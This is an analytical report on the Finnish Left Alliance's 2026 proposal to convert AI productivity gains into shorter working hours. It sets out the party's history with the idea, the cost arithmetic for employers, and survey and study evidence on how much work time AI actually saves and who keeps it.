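# The Finnish Left Alliance's 2026 proposal to turn AI productivity gains into shorter working hours

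## What the Left Alliance proposed and where the proposal came from

In the last week of August 2026, the parliamentary group of the Left Alliance (Vasemmistoliitto), a left-wing opposition party in Finland, published four packages of measures on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The first would give workers more free time in return for the productivity that AI adds. Of the other three, one covers workers' say over AI and their retraining, one covers jobs and tax revenue if AI replaces work, and one covers European rules and technology. Kansan Uutiset, or KU, a newspaper close to the party, reported on all four on 27 August.

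The first package addresses the possibility that AI will let people do the same work in less time. The value of the time saved might go only to company owners, and the group wants employees to receive a share of it as free time. It therefore proposes a broad trial of shorter normal working hours.

Under the second, employees would take part in decisions about how their workplace uses AI. Because AI may require employers to change job descriptions, the group also calls for more investment in retraining and further training, and for a new adult education allowance (aikuiskoulutustuki) to support this training. The previous allowance provided income to employees on study leave until the current government abolished it.

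The third package covers the case where AI replaces work altogether, which would put tax revenue at risk along with jobs. The group wants the state to keep employment up through active industrial policy and to protect its revenue by shifting the emphasis of taxation. It also proposes a public guarantee of a job (työtakuu) for people who have been out of work for a long time.

In the fourth, the group demands better EU regulation and a sovereign European ability to develop AI. It argues that without this ability, the EU will come to depend on American or Chinese technology and on the interests of the great powers behind it. The group also wants profits made in the EU to stay there.

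Aino-Kaisa Pekonen, the member of parliament who chairs the group, told KU that politicians must decide where they want AI to take working life and then work towards it. She said her party has chosen "a humane and meaningful working life". She argued that shorter hours would make room for the things that matter most in people's lives and let people share work more evenly.

The two reasons for shorter hours have different implications for employers. If productivity gains make the shorter hours possible, the same staff produces the same output in less time, without new hires. Work-sharing, in which each person works less so that the same work employs more people, requires the employer to hire. Both reasons appear throughout the party's earlier papers, usually together.

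The proposal KU describes is an opposition group's statement of aims, not a bill, and the group has no majority to pass one. KU's report doesn't give the trial's length, the number of workplaces, a target for weekly hours, the terms of pay, the cost or who would bear it. The most serious gap is pay, because a shorter week at an unchanged monthly wage raises the cost of each hour, which higher productivity, profits or public money would have to cover. A shorter week with a matching pay cut is close to ordinary part-time work.

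### The party and the political moment

Minja Koskela, a member of parliament, leads the Left Alliance. Her party opposes the right-wing government of Prime Minister Petteri Orpo of the National Coalition Party. The government's term is nearing its end, and Finland elects a new parliament in spring 2027. The four packages came out in the same week as the parliamentary group's summer meeting in Jyväskylä, in central Finland.

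Unemployment is central to the party's case against Orpo. In the Left Alliance's release *Aino-Kaisa Pekonen* (2026), dated 31 August, Pekonen said that Finland had the worst unemployment crisis in Europe and that the number of long-term unemployed was approaching the record of the 1990s depression. She gave no figures for either statement, and she was speaking as an opponent of the government in the week of its last budget session, so the claim about Europe is best read as the party's own view. Concern about unemployment does explain why the group presents shorter hours partly as a way to share out work. But the remedy Pekonen named that day was to restore the protected portion of earnings, the pay from odd jobs that people can keep without a cut in their benefits.

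By that summer, AI had also become part of the Finnish argument about jobs. Jessi Jokelainen, the Left Alliance MP who has written most on the subject for the party, told the Jyväskylä meeting that in the previous six months several Finnish listed companies had announced change negotiations (the formal talks that precede layoffs) because of AI. The Left Alliance published the text of her speech in its release *Jessi Jokelainen* (2026) of 26 August. She also cited the finance ministry's aim of bringing AI into the whole public sector and raising its productivity by 20 percent by 2031, which in her view would inevitably mean dismissals. An employer that raises productivity by a fifth can cut staff, expand services or shorten hours, and the first package is in effect a case for shorter hours.

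Public finances may be the harder problem for the proposal. Several parties have signed up to a "debt brake", an agreement on consolidating the budget, and discussions in August were about net savings of 8 to 11 billion euros over the next parliamentary term. Koskela rejected that amount in her speech to the meeting, which the party published on 26 August as the release *Minja Koskela* (2026). For comparison, she put the Orpo government's net savings over the current term at 2.8 billion euros. She instead offered a list of measures worth about nine billion euros, most of them on the revenue side. She said the party would be ready to choose from the list but would not use all of it in one term. If a trial of shorter hours needs public money, it will have to compete for funding while parliament is focused on savings.

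In the same speech, Koskela named shorter working hours among the large ideas that the party will not stop talking about, together with basic income, a carbon dividend and a foreign policy that strengthens human rights. Shorter hours were not on her list of top aims for the election, which were more practical: a new adult education allowance, the return of the child supplement in unemployment benefit, tax-deductible union dues and the protected portion of earnings. Of these, only the allowance, from the second package, was also on the August list.

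Other reports from that week are consistent with this. KU's *Koulutusta, ympäristöpolitiikkaa ja asevarustelua* (2026) covers the MPs' speeches in Jyväskylä on subjects including education cuts, health funding, basic income and defence spending, but does not mention the four packages. Two days later, Koskela told the paper that she expected the economy and security to dominate the autumn session. The party would also keep AI and climate change on the agenda, according to KU's *Täällähän on ihan hirveästi ihmisiä!* (2026).

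### How the idea developed inside the party

The Left Alliance's parliamentary group had made much the same proposal in 2024, in a 22-page paper called *Teknologian ja tekoälyn on hyödytettävä kaikkia* ("Technology and AI must benefit everyone"). KU covered it at the time as a plan to rein in the large technology companies, strengthen the position of workers and give people more rights over their own data. Working hours took up a small part of the paper, in a chapter on the digital economy and working life.

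The argument there is conditional, as it is in 2026. If automation and AI reduce the need for human labour and raise productivity, society must redivide the remaining work and the value it produces. One way to do so is a shorter working week "at the same or nearly the same pay". The recommendation is to compensate workers for technology-driven productivity with shorter *statutory* hours, starting with a broad trial across different kinds of workplaces and jobs. This goes further than anything in KU's report of August 2026.

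Most of the other August measures are also in the 2024 paper. It recommends guaranteed employment for the long-term unemployed and a real chance for everyone to update their skills or learn a new occupation. Workers would get a real say in decisions about surveillance, data and algorithmic management systems, through a stronger interpretation of the existing law on cooperation between employers and staff. A separate chapter calls for active industrial policy, several times the current EU funding for digitalisation and strategic autonomy, and more European production capacity in important technologies. It also contains two ideas on ownership and control that are missing from KU's account of the August packages: compulsory employee representation in the governing bodies of companies with more than 25 staff, and a fund that would pay employees a set share of their company's dividends.

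The group assembled its four packages from positions it held before the AI news of 2026 and presented them under the heading of AI at work. It left out some of its more demanding positions, at least in the version that KU reported.

The Left Alliance's programme of aims for 2025–2028, *Yhdessä vahvempia* ("Stronger together"), sets the goal of a 30-hour week in its chapter on working life. The shorter week is to apply as widely as possible across different sectors, without lowering pay. The transition is to include a trial in companies and the public sector "with different models of working time and pay". The programme lists the rapid development of AI and automation, which it calls the fourth industrial revolution, as one of four global forces acting on the Finnish economy. It warns that without political intervention the benefits of technology have historically gone to elites. It also sets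 the job guarantee at 12 months, with the public and third sectors as employers of last resort.

The programme also gives other reasons for shorter hours. According to its opening chapter, too much of the country's labour goes into making conspicuous consumption possible, when less work could secure a good life for everyone. That argument does not depend on AI raising productivity, although the August case, as KU reports it, relies on the productivity gain.

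In March 2026 Jokelainen combined the AI argument with the 30-hour week in an 11-page Left Alliance paper, *Tekoäly muuttaa työtä* (2026) ("AI changes work"). She starts from an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 20 percent of Finns work in occupations where AI could replace a significant part of the tasks, and that AI will affect some 60 percent of jobs in some way. Her chapter on working time separates the two reasons for shorter hours more clearly than the other texts do, and applies them to different kinds of work. Knowledge workers may be able to do the same job in less time, and can take the gain as free time. In logistics, customer service, administration and parts of the service sector, where she expects automation to replace labour, shorter hours are meant to prevent technological unemployment and divide the remaining work more evenly.

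The paper also argues from history that the labour movement has always taken its share of productivity growth partly in wages and partly in time. Jokelainen says the political right and business opposed the eight-hour day and the five-day week with exactly the arguments they now use against a four-day week. The implication is that their objections should carry less weight now because they were wrong before. This history is some evidence against the general claim that shorter hours ruin economies, but it does little to show whether a particular cut, at a particular time and rate of pay, is affordable. A trial would have to test that.

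The party leader took up the argument two months later in the Left Alliance's 21 May release, *Minja Koskela* (2026). Koskela repeated the point about the eight-hour day almost word for word in support of a call for a trial from Jarkko Eloranta, who chairs SAK, one of Finland's central trade union confederations. She argued that the combination of mass unemployment and growing burnout was unsustainable, and that AI and automation in particular forced the country to look for new solutions. She also made the most definite political promise on the idea so far, though it covers only a trial. If the Left Alliance joins negotiations to form a government after the election, a trial will be one of its aims for the government programme.

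The wording on pay changed most over these two years. In 2024 the group accepted "nearly the same" pay, which allows for some loss. The programme of aims rules out lower pay as the end result but calls for the trial to test different pay models, presumably not all of which would maintain full wages. Jokelainen's paper likewise sets unchanged earnings as the target in collective bargaining and includes several pay models in the trial. By August the reported text did not mention pay. KU's report does not show whether the group left pay open on purpose, to keep employers and possible coalition partners in the conversation, or merely wrote a shorter text.

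### The March paper and the August packages

The two texts of 2026 are similar enough to be confused, but they differ in standing. Jokelainen's paper bears the party's name and in places is written on the party's behalf. However, the Left Alliance's release *Jessi Jokelainen* (2026) of 21 March, which accompanied the paper, presents the measures as hers, and the party's release *Jessi Jokelainen* (2026) of 26 June again refers to them as her own initiative. The August packages come from the whole parliamentary group.

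| Measure | March paper (Jokelainen) | August packages (the group), as KU reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Broad trial of shorter hours | Yes, with several models of hours and pay, in companies and the public sector | Yes, without further detail |
| Shorter hours at unchanged earnings as an aim in all collective bargaining | Yes | No |
| Legal maximum of 30 hours a week in the 2030s | Yes | No |
| Adult education allowance | Yes: restore it, and open it to people without a long-standing job | Yes: a new allowance |
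| Workers' part in decisions on AI | Only a general call for shared discussion and rules at workplaces | Yes |
| Shift in taxation | Yes, with named taxes | Yes, without named taxes |
| Basic income | Yes | No |
| Job guarantee for the long-term unemployed | No | Yes |
| Active industrial policy | No | Yes |
| EU role in regulating AI | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| European capacity to develop AI | No | Yes |

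A "no" in the last column means only that KU did not report the measure; a fuller text from the group might contain it.

The August version is much the more cautious of the two on working time. Jokelainen proposes a trial, then gradual cuts through collective agreements (the contracts between unions and employers that set pay and hours), then a change in the law. The group asks only for the trial. The party's programme includes the 30-hour week and the group's 2024 paper included shorter statutory hours, so this doesn't mean the group has rejected the later steps. But Jokelainen's timetable puts a 30-hour law in the 2030s, and the group has not endorsed that timetable in the packages as reported.

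In other respects the August text is broader than the March paper. It gives employees a say in decisions about AI, where the March paper mainly offers them training, and it adds a job guarantee and European technological independence. Basic income, by contrast, has dropped out of the packages as KU describes them, although the programme of aims supports it. Jokelainen treats it as the social security model of the 2030s and defended it in Jyväskylä the week the packages came out. A job guarantee and a basic income respond to the same fear, but the guarantee, which the group chose for these packages, keeps paid work as the normal source of a livelihood, whereas basic income loosens that tie.

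Both texts assume that AI will deliver a gain worth sharing, but Jokelainen has since cast some doubt on how soon that will happen. In the Left Alliance's release *Jessi Jokelainen* (2026) of 30 September, a month after the packages, she accused the government of overestimating the productivity benefits of AI in public administration. She noted that the state had set aside ten million euros for its AI investment programme, while experts put the needs of the wider public sector far higher, and that both the systems and the skills were still inadequate. In her view, AI produces no efficiency unless people know how to use it. The public sector is one of the two places where her own paper proposes to run the trial, so if she is right, a public employer that joined early might have to shorten hours before AI had saved any.

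## How a productivity gain can pay for a shorter week

The Left Alliance's first package relies on productivity gains to make more free time possible. The amount of free time depends on the size of the gain and how much of it goes to other things.

### The arithmetic of hours

If productivity (output per hour worked) rises by a fraction g, each hour yields 1 + g times as much as before, so the previous output of an H-hour week takes H / (1 + g) hours. With a 10 percent gain, a 40-hour week falls to 36.4 hours. The saving is 3.6 hours rather than 4 because each hour given up would have produced 10 percent more than before.

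That result assumes employees take the whole gain as time. If they take only a share s of it, hours fall to H / (1 + s·g). Taking half of the same 10 percent gain cuts the week from 40 hours to 38.1, and weekly output still rises by 4.8 percent. The extra output can go to higher pay, profits or other uses.

The productivity gain required for a given cut in hours is the old hours divided by the new ones, minus one. Going from 37.5 hours a week to 30, the party's long-term goal, shortens the week by 20 percent but requires a gain of 25 percent. Going from 40 hours to 30 requires 33 percent. Working hours differ between Finnish workplaces. *Kello raksuttaa mennyttä aikaa* (Ahtela 2015), a review of working-time rules for the public innovation fund Sitra, gives the normal working day in 2010 as 8 hours for industrial workers on day shifts, 7.5 for salaried staff in industry and 7.25 in municipal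 offices. A municipal office with those hours would need a gain of only 21 percent to reach a 30-hour week.

The wait for a shorter week depends on how fast productivity grows. According to Statistics Finland's *Growth and productivity measures 2025*, labour productivity in the private sector grew by 1.8 percent in 2024 and, on preliminary data, by 1.4 percent in 2025. The table compares the 2025 rate with a slower and a faster one. It assumes that output stays the same and that employees take the whole gain as shorter hours.

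| Cut in weekly hours | Gain needed | Years at 1% a year | Years at 1.4% a year | Years at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 to 35 | 7% | 7 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 37.5 to 30 | 25% | 22 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 40 to 30 | 33% | 29 | 21 | 10 |

If ordinary growth keeps paying for wage rises and AI adds another 1 percent a year, the extra gain would pay for a 30-hour week in about 22 years, or in about 41 if half of it were used for other things.

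Even if Jokelainen's 30-hour law came only at the end of the 2030s, 13 years from now, productivity would have to grow about 1.7 percent every year to make up for the cut from 37.5 hours, or about 2.2 percent for the cut from 40 hours. Productivity growth in Finland's private sector reached the lower rate in 2024. But all of the growth would have to go to free time, so weekly pay after inflation would stay the same for 13 years unless owners or taxpayers bore some of the cost.

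National productivity growth figures also overstate what a single workplace has to share. Statistics Finland attributes 0.7 percentage points of the 1.8 percent growth in 2024 to reallocation between industries. When labour moves from less productive industries to more productive ones, average productivity rises even if no individual job has become more productive. In 2025 this effect was only 0.1 percentage points.

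### What the employer pays

Unit labour cost, the amount paid in labour for one unit of output, is what matters to an employer. Take a worker who earns 750 euros for 37.5 hours, or 20 euros an hour, and makes 10 units an hour. Each unit costs 2 euros in labour. At 30 hours and the same weekly pay, the hourly wage rises 25 percent to 25 euros. If the worker now makes 12.5 units an hour, a unit still costs 2 euros. If productivity has risen by only 10 percent, to 11 units an hour, a unit costs 2.27 euros, about 14 percent more. With no productivity gain, it costs 2.50 euros.

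At 11 units an hour, a 30-hour worker makes 330 units a week, down from 375. To restore the old output, the employer has to hire about 14 percent more people at the full weekly wage, which matches the rise in unit cost. So the two reasons for shorter hours can apply in the same workplace. The productivity gain covers part of the cut in hours, and the rest is work-sharing, which somebody has to pay for. A pay cut of 5 percent, which might count as the "nearly the same pay" of the group's 2024 paper, would reduce the rise in unit cost from 14 to about 8 percent.

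Exporters have the least room to pass higher costs on to their customers. Markkanen, Siikanen and Valmari estimated how a 32-hour week would affect Finland's goods exports in nine large commodity markets in *What Would a Four-day Work Week Cost Finnish Exports?* Without a productivity gain to offset the lost hours, export revenue would fall by about 2.4 billion euros, or 6.4 percent, over the period they studied. In capital-intensive industries, the least profitable producers might have to leave the market. This estimate is evidence against cutting hours without a productivity gain, but it has little bearing on a cut that a gain has already offset.

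Finland has also lengthened its working year, by 24 hours from 2017, under the Competitiveness Pact between the government, unions and employers. Markkanen and colleagues estimate that the pact raised export revenue in the same markets by about 239 million euros, or 0.6 percent.

The gain can also come from sources other than AI. In the 1990s some Finnish manufacturers replaced the eight-hour shift with two six-hour shifts, so that the machines ran for twelve hours a day. The researcher Timo Anttila describes the scheme in *Jos työviikko olisi neljä päivää?* (2017), an essay collection from STTK, a trade union confederation for salaried employees. Most of the companies kept pay the same. Those that started when demand was good could afford this because they used their equipment more, shortened breaks and raised productivity. The method suits factories with expensive machines and customers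 for the extra output. It helps offices much less, because equipment is a small part of their costs. With shorter breaks, employees also had to work harder in return for some of their free time.

### Other claims on the same gain

A worker who produces 2,000 euros' worth of output in a 40-hour week would produce 200 euros more with a 10 percent productivity gain. If the worker then worked 3.6 fewer hours a week, output would return to 2,000 euros, leaving none of the gain for a pay rise, profits, taxes or lower prices. Someone else, probably the owners or customers, would have to pay for a 3 percent pay rise on top of the shorter week.

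Some productivity gains are already expected to go to higher wages. *Työn tuottavuuskasvu alkaa kiihtyä* (2026), a forecast from the Finnish economic research institute Labore, has average earnings rising by 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.5 percent in 2027, supported partly by faster productivity growth. The Left Alliance's discussion paper on the economy, *Tulevaisuuden talous* (2025), called for contractual wages to rise by about 7 percent over 2025 and 2026 to restore purchasing power lost to inflation. It also repeated the 2024 call for shorter statutory hours. Both are possible if ordinary growth or profits pay for the wage increase and the additional gain from AI pays for the shorter hours, but the paper does not set out such a division.

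In the Left Alliance's March release, Jokelainen says the free time should come at the expense of dividends. Profits can pay for some reduction in hours, but they also pay for investment. In *A long productivity slump weighed on the economy*, Kostiainen (2026), an economist at the bank Nordea, argues that Finland will catch up with its peers only through bold adoption of new technology and investment that permanently raises productivity. If companies funded a shorter week with money they would otherwise have invested, they would slow the growth needed to pay for further cuts in hours. Dividends are a better source in this respect.

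When all the companies in a market use the same AI tools, competition pushes them to cut prices, so customers get much of the productivity gain without having to negotiate for it. A company that has already used its gain to shorten hours can't match those cuts without losing money. The first employer to shorten hours may therefore be able to afford the change at first but find it expensive after a few years.

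The state also has a claim on the gain, because it taxes pay, profits and consumption but not free time. Labore's *Koulutus, tuottavuus ja talouskasvu* (2026), a statement to parliament's audit committee, reports a close statistical link between swings in private-sector productivity growth and changes in Finland's public debt ratio. If hours fall but pay stays the same, the state keeps the income tax it has but loses the increase that higher pay would have brought. In his 2017 essay for STTK, Jaakko Kiander, then a director at the pension insurer Ilmarinen, argued that a general cut in hours was unlikely because the surplus from growth would have to go to pensions and health care for an ageing population. His argument is stronger now that several parties have signed up to the debt brake.

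### How Finland divided earlier gains

Past generations took some of their productivity growth as free time, as Jokelainen says, but much more as pay. The Finnish working year has fallen from about 2,400 hours a century ago, by Kiander's account, to a little over 1,600 now. The reductions came between 1917 and 1992 and averaged about half a percent a year. Hours also fell in other rich countries, from between 2,700 and 3,500 a year in the late 19th century to between 1,300 and 1,800, according to figures quoted in Human Progress' *Working hours in wealthy countries declined by half over last 150 years*.

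The news site The Nomad Today, using Statistics Finland's data, reports that in the 1990s value added grew by 2 percent a year while hours worked fell by 1 percent, which implies productivity growth of about 3 percent. Productivity grew at about the same rate in the 1980s. At that pace, cutting hours by half a percent a year uses about a sixth of the gain. The half-percent and 3 percent figures cover different periods, so the fraction is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with Kiander's judgement that most of the potential went to consumption.

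Since the early 1990s, Finns have taken an even smaller share of productivity gains as free time. Output per hour rose by 67 percent between the third quarter of 1990 and the end of 2025, according to the Eurostat index reproduced in Trading Economics' *Finland Productivity*. If Finns had taken all of that gain as free time, a 40-hour week would now be about 24 hours. But there has been no general cut in working hours since 1992, and Ahtela cites a survey in which employees' average working time barely changed over the two decades to 2013. The index peaked at the end of 2017 and was still nearly 2 percent below that peak eight years later, so there was no gain over that period to take as free time.

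Kiander offers several explanations. As necessities became cheaper, households chose to buy more housing, leisure and new kinds of products instead of working less. Productivity growth slowed, which left less to share, and global competition weakened the unions' bargaining position. In *Lyhyempi työaika*, a report for STTK, Kuokkanen (2026), a researcher at the technical research centre VTT, concludes that a general cut in hours would probably require both faster productivity growth and unions that give shorter hours at least as much priority as pay rises. A law could impose shorter hours without the unions' agreement, but it would not provide the productivity growth.

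A fall in total hours can also come from lost work rather than added free time. In the 1990s, Finland's hours fell largely because of a deep recession. Anttila observes that working time shrinks in a downturn, often unfairly, through dismissals and temporary layoffs. That decade is the Left Alliance's best historical argument for work-sharing, because the cut in hours was concentrated on people who lost their jobs.

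The standard week has been 40 hours since 1969, and most of the later reduction in working time came as longer holidays and extra days off. Employers can schedule holidays for quiet periods, but a 30-hour week would affect them all year round.

### Why an average gain is not everyone's gain

AI saves more time in some jobs than in others because jobs consist of different tasks. If AI makes tasks that fill a share a of the working week k times as fast, the week's work takes 1 − a + a/k of the old time. Suppose a programmer spends 40 percent of the week writing code and AI doubles the speed of that part. The same work then takes 80 percent of the time, which matches the move from 37.5 hours to 30. A nurse who spends 10 percent of the week on records, and can do them in half the time with AI, could do the old work in 35.6 hours. A bus driver's route takes as long as it did before. These figures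 are invented for illustration and are not time savings measured by researchers.

On a 30-hour week at unchanged pay, the programmer's unit labour cost stays the same, the nurse's rises by about 19 percent and the driver's by 25 percent. To maintain its service, a hospital needs roughly 19 percent more nurses, and a bus company roughly 25 percent more drivers.

In some public services, the time AI saves is already intended for other work. In its March paper, the Left Alliance looks forward to AI taking over patient notes and exam marking so that doctors and teachers can concentrate on patients and pupils. That would improve the service, but an hour a doctor spends on patients cannot also be time off.

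Even for programmers, AI helps with only part of the work. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* describes Convictional, a 12-person software company whose chief executive, Roger Kirkness, moved it to a 32-hour week at full pay because of AI. He told Axios that AI speeds up writing code but not everything else, and that the free day is meant to keep people fresh for creative work. His decision therefore depends partly on the hope that rested people work better. Kuokkanen notes that some studies suggest they do, though researchers have found the link between shorter hours and productivity hard to prove.

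### By firm, by sector or across the economy

At Convictional, the employees who use the tools get the free time, and the company pays for it from its own gain, so no money has to move between workplaces. But employees elsewhere receive nothing, and the arrangement depends on the employer's goodwill. Axios reports that larger companies find the change harder and that firms strongly prefer layoffs, which please investors.

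Finland made its last large cut in working hours through sector agreements. In the mid-1980s, central pay settlements cut 100 hours from the working year for people on a 40-hour week. On a year of about 1,800 hours, this required a productivity gain of just under 6 percent. Ahtela records that earnings did not fall, but that sectors carried out the cut in different ways. Most shortened the week. Hourly paid workers in manufacturing and construction got 12.5 extra days off a year, and manufacturers paid separate compensation for them. Construction later combined the compensation with public holiday pay in a 7.7 percent supplement to the hourly wage. The extra days off in construction are now unpaid and have in practice disappeared, so workers there get higher hourly pay instead of shorter hours.

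Such an agreement can follow the average productivity gain in a sector. Companies that gain less than the average then face higher unit costs, while those that gain more keep the difference. Working hours still vary between sectors, sometimes widely. In 2010, the longest and shortest normal working years in Ahtela's comparison differed by about 170 hours, roughly a month's work.

A law that covers the whole economy would give nurses and bus drivers the same free time as programmers, but most of the money would have to come from taxes for hospitals, and from higher fares or subsidies for bus companies. The municipal trials of the 1990s suggest how the cost might be shared. Anttila reports that hours fell by about 20 percent and pay by 7 to 8 percent, and that the state paid half the wage costs of the unemployed people the municipalities hired. Even after the pay cut, each hour of work cost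 about 16 percent more than before.

Kuokkanen points out that exchanging pay rises for free time appeals most to people who already earn more than they need, while low-paid workers may be unable to afford even a small loss of income. Part-time workers, who made up 18 percent of Finnish employees in 2022, pose a further difficulty. Someone who already works 30 hours would gain no free time from a 30-hour norm, but would now be working full time and could expect the full-time wage, a 25 percent rise with no change in hours. The March paper partly addresses this with a separate pay supplement for part-time work, but does not specify the amount or who would pay it.

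## How much working time AI saves, and who gets it

Moving from a 37.5-hour week to 30 hours without losing output means doing the same work in a fifth less time. Most people who use AI at work report saving far less than that, though a minority report more. Even a large saving on individual tasks allows a shorter week only if the employer still gets as much finished work as before and gives employees the time off instead of extra work. There is good evidence that AI saves time on tasks and patchier evidence that it increases output, but the findings on working hours have so far been discouraging.

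### Time saved on tasks

Some of the most useful figures on ordinary employees come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reported the average time saving.

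Suh and Oh, two economists at South Korea's central bank, surveyed 5,512 workers in the country in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). They asked how AI had changed the time each task took and compared the answers with people's actual working hours. About half of the users had saved almost no time, while a small group reported savings of more than 20 percent, enough for a 30-hour week. Among tasks, the largest saving was 11.8 percent, for problem-solving and data analysis. A few tasks took longer with AI, mainly physical coordination and handling customer complaints.

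Savings are just as uneven in the United States. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 workers that summer, using an online panel rather than a random sample. More than half did not use AI regularly. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9 percent who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. In information and technology, 74 percent of workers saved at least an hour a week, compared with 26 percent in health care and social assistance. Most American users seem to save little. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of the workers who used AI said it had cut one or two hours from their tasks.

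People who work mostly with data and text report much larger savings. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 "digital workers" in the United States, Britain and Australia. Many of the researchers who ran the first survey work for Google, which sells AI, and the AI company Glean sponsors the institute that published the second.

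| Survey | Group | Reported saving per week | Share of a 37.5-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations | about 1.1 hours | 3% |
| Suh and Oh | Korean workers who had used AI in the past week | about 1.4 hours | 3.8% |
| Suh and Oh | All Korean workers, including non-users | about half an hour | 1.4% |
| Codreanu and colleagues | Scientists | nearly 7 hours | nearly 19% |
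| Los Angeles Times | Digital workers who use AI | about 11 hours | 29% |
| Needed for a 30-hour week | | 7.5 hours | 20% |

The hours in the Danish and Korean rows are converted from percentages using a Finnish 37.5-hour week, while the percentages for the other two surveys are converted from hours.

Workers estimated all these savings themselves, which meant guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. Experiments that time people directly have produced mixed results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites speed-ups of 21 to 56 percent on isolated programming tasks, but also a 19 percent slowdown among experienced developers working on open-source projects. Even the largest speed-up applies to one kind of task, which fills only part of a working week.

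### From saved time to finished output

Speeding up one task raises a company's output only if the later stages of the work can keep up. Software development is a good place to test this because each stage leaves a digital record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

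The tools came in three generations, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. With all three, developers made 180 percent more commits, the small recorded changes that make up software. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions sent to users.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, decide whether to accept it and prepare the release. At each stage, the researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of the previous stage and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. In the standard formula for this kind of production, if code C and human effort H have equal weight, a stage produces

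Y = (0.5·C⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output (Y) rises by 21 percent. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26 percent. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights give a ceiling. A company can exceed that ceiling only if AI also takes over some of the reviewing and deciding, or if people do more of it.

A 30-hour week requires a 25 percent productivity gain. Releases rose 30 percent, but the study did not measure the developers' working hours, so some of the increase may have come from longer days. Customers also have to want the extra software. In the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the supply of new apps generally grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A company that publishes more apps for the same number of users has little extra revenue to spend on shorter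 hours. The study leaves out most of the software that companies build for themselves or for other businesses, where the extra output may be worth more.

He and colleagues studied one company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it becomes part of the product. The researchers tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience, and the company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat.

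These are among the largest gains measured in an ordinary workplace, but some of the work shifted to reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Gains were almost zero in the oldest parts of the code. The company gave its staff unlimited access to commercial AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

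Scientists face a similar bottleneck. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. AI speeds up computation and writing, but someone still has to run the physical experiments and validate the results.

Checking AI output also uses up some of the saved time. The digital workers in the Los Angeles Times article spent more than six hours a week checking it, correcting mistakes and rerunning prompts, and more than a third of their AI sessions failed outright. If their estimate of 11 hours saved does not already allow for this work, the real saving is less than five hours. In Denmark, 35 percent of the new AI-related work that Humlum and Vestergaard identified consists of quality review, ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, a tenth had extra work because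 of AI, most of it from monitoring and responding to their students' use.

An employer therefore can't safely base working hours on the time saved in one job. If programmers get a shorter week because they write code faster, the people who review that code may need more hours.

### Who gets the time

Management at the company that He and colleagues studied decided in advance to use the gain to pursue twice the output per engineer, rather than the same output in fewer hours. Lazer and colleagues found similar pressure among American workers. Of those who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66 percent said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent of those who said only a few people use it. Workers sometimes do more without being asked, as the scientists did when they put most of the seven hours they saved back into research.

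Danish chatbot users also spent most of the time they saved on work. Humlum and Vestergaard, who let people give more than one answer, found that 85 percent used the saved time for other tasks, about 30 percent did more of the same task, and fewer than 10 percent took extra breaks or leisure. In Korea, by contrast, Suh and Oh found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time workers saved and the change in their output, and concluded that workers mostly kept the gain as leisure during the working day.

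The two results may be closer than they look. Suh and Oh inferred leisure from the lack of extra output rather than observing it, and they asked about output task by task. A clerk who saves an hour on reports and spends it helping a colleague would show a time saving with no increase in reports. In the Danish survey, employees said directly what they did with the time, although they may have been reluctant to admit to idleness.

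If the Korean interpretation is right, it is the best support in these studies for the first package, because an employer who gets no output from the saved time loses nothing by letting people go home. But the average user saves only 1.4 hours a week, in scattered minutes that would have to be combined into an earlier finish on Fridays. Employees would also have to reveal that they have spare time, and they might reasonably fear that the employer would fill it with work.

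So far, official records in Denmark show no reduction in hours. Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' answers to their survey with monthly administrative data on pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2024, the average effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects above 2 percent. The result was the same for daily users, workers who reported large productivity gains, and workplaces that encouraged AI. Most workers in these occupations negotiate with their employers every year, so both sides had opportunities to change hours or pay.

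Two percent of a 37.5-hour week is 45 minutes. The average reported saving was only a little over an hour, so the study's results allow that users could have received up to two-thirds of it as shorter hours, but not all of it. Recorded hours would also miss any slack during the day. The more serious limitation is that the records end before the software company adopted coding agents in 2025.

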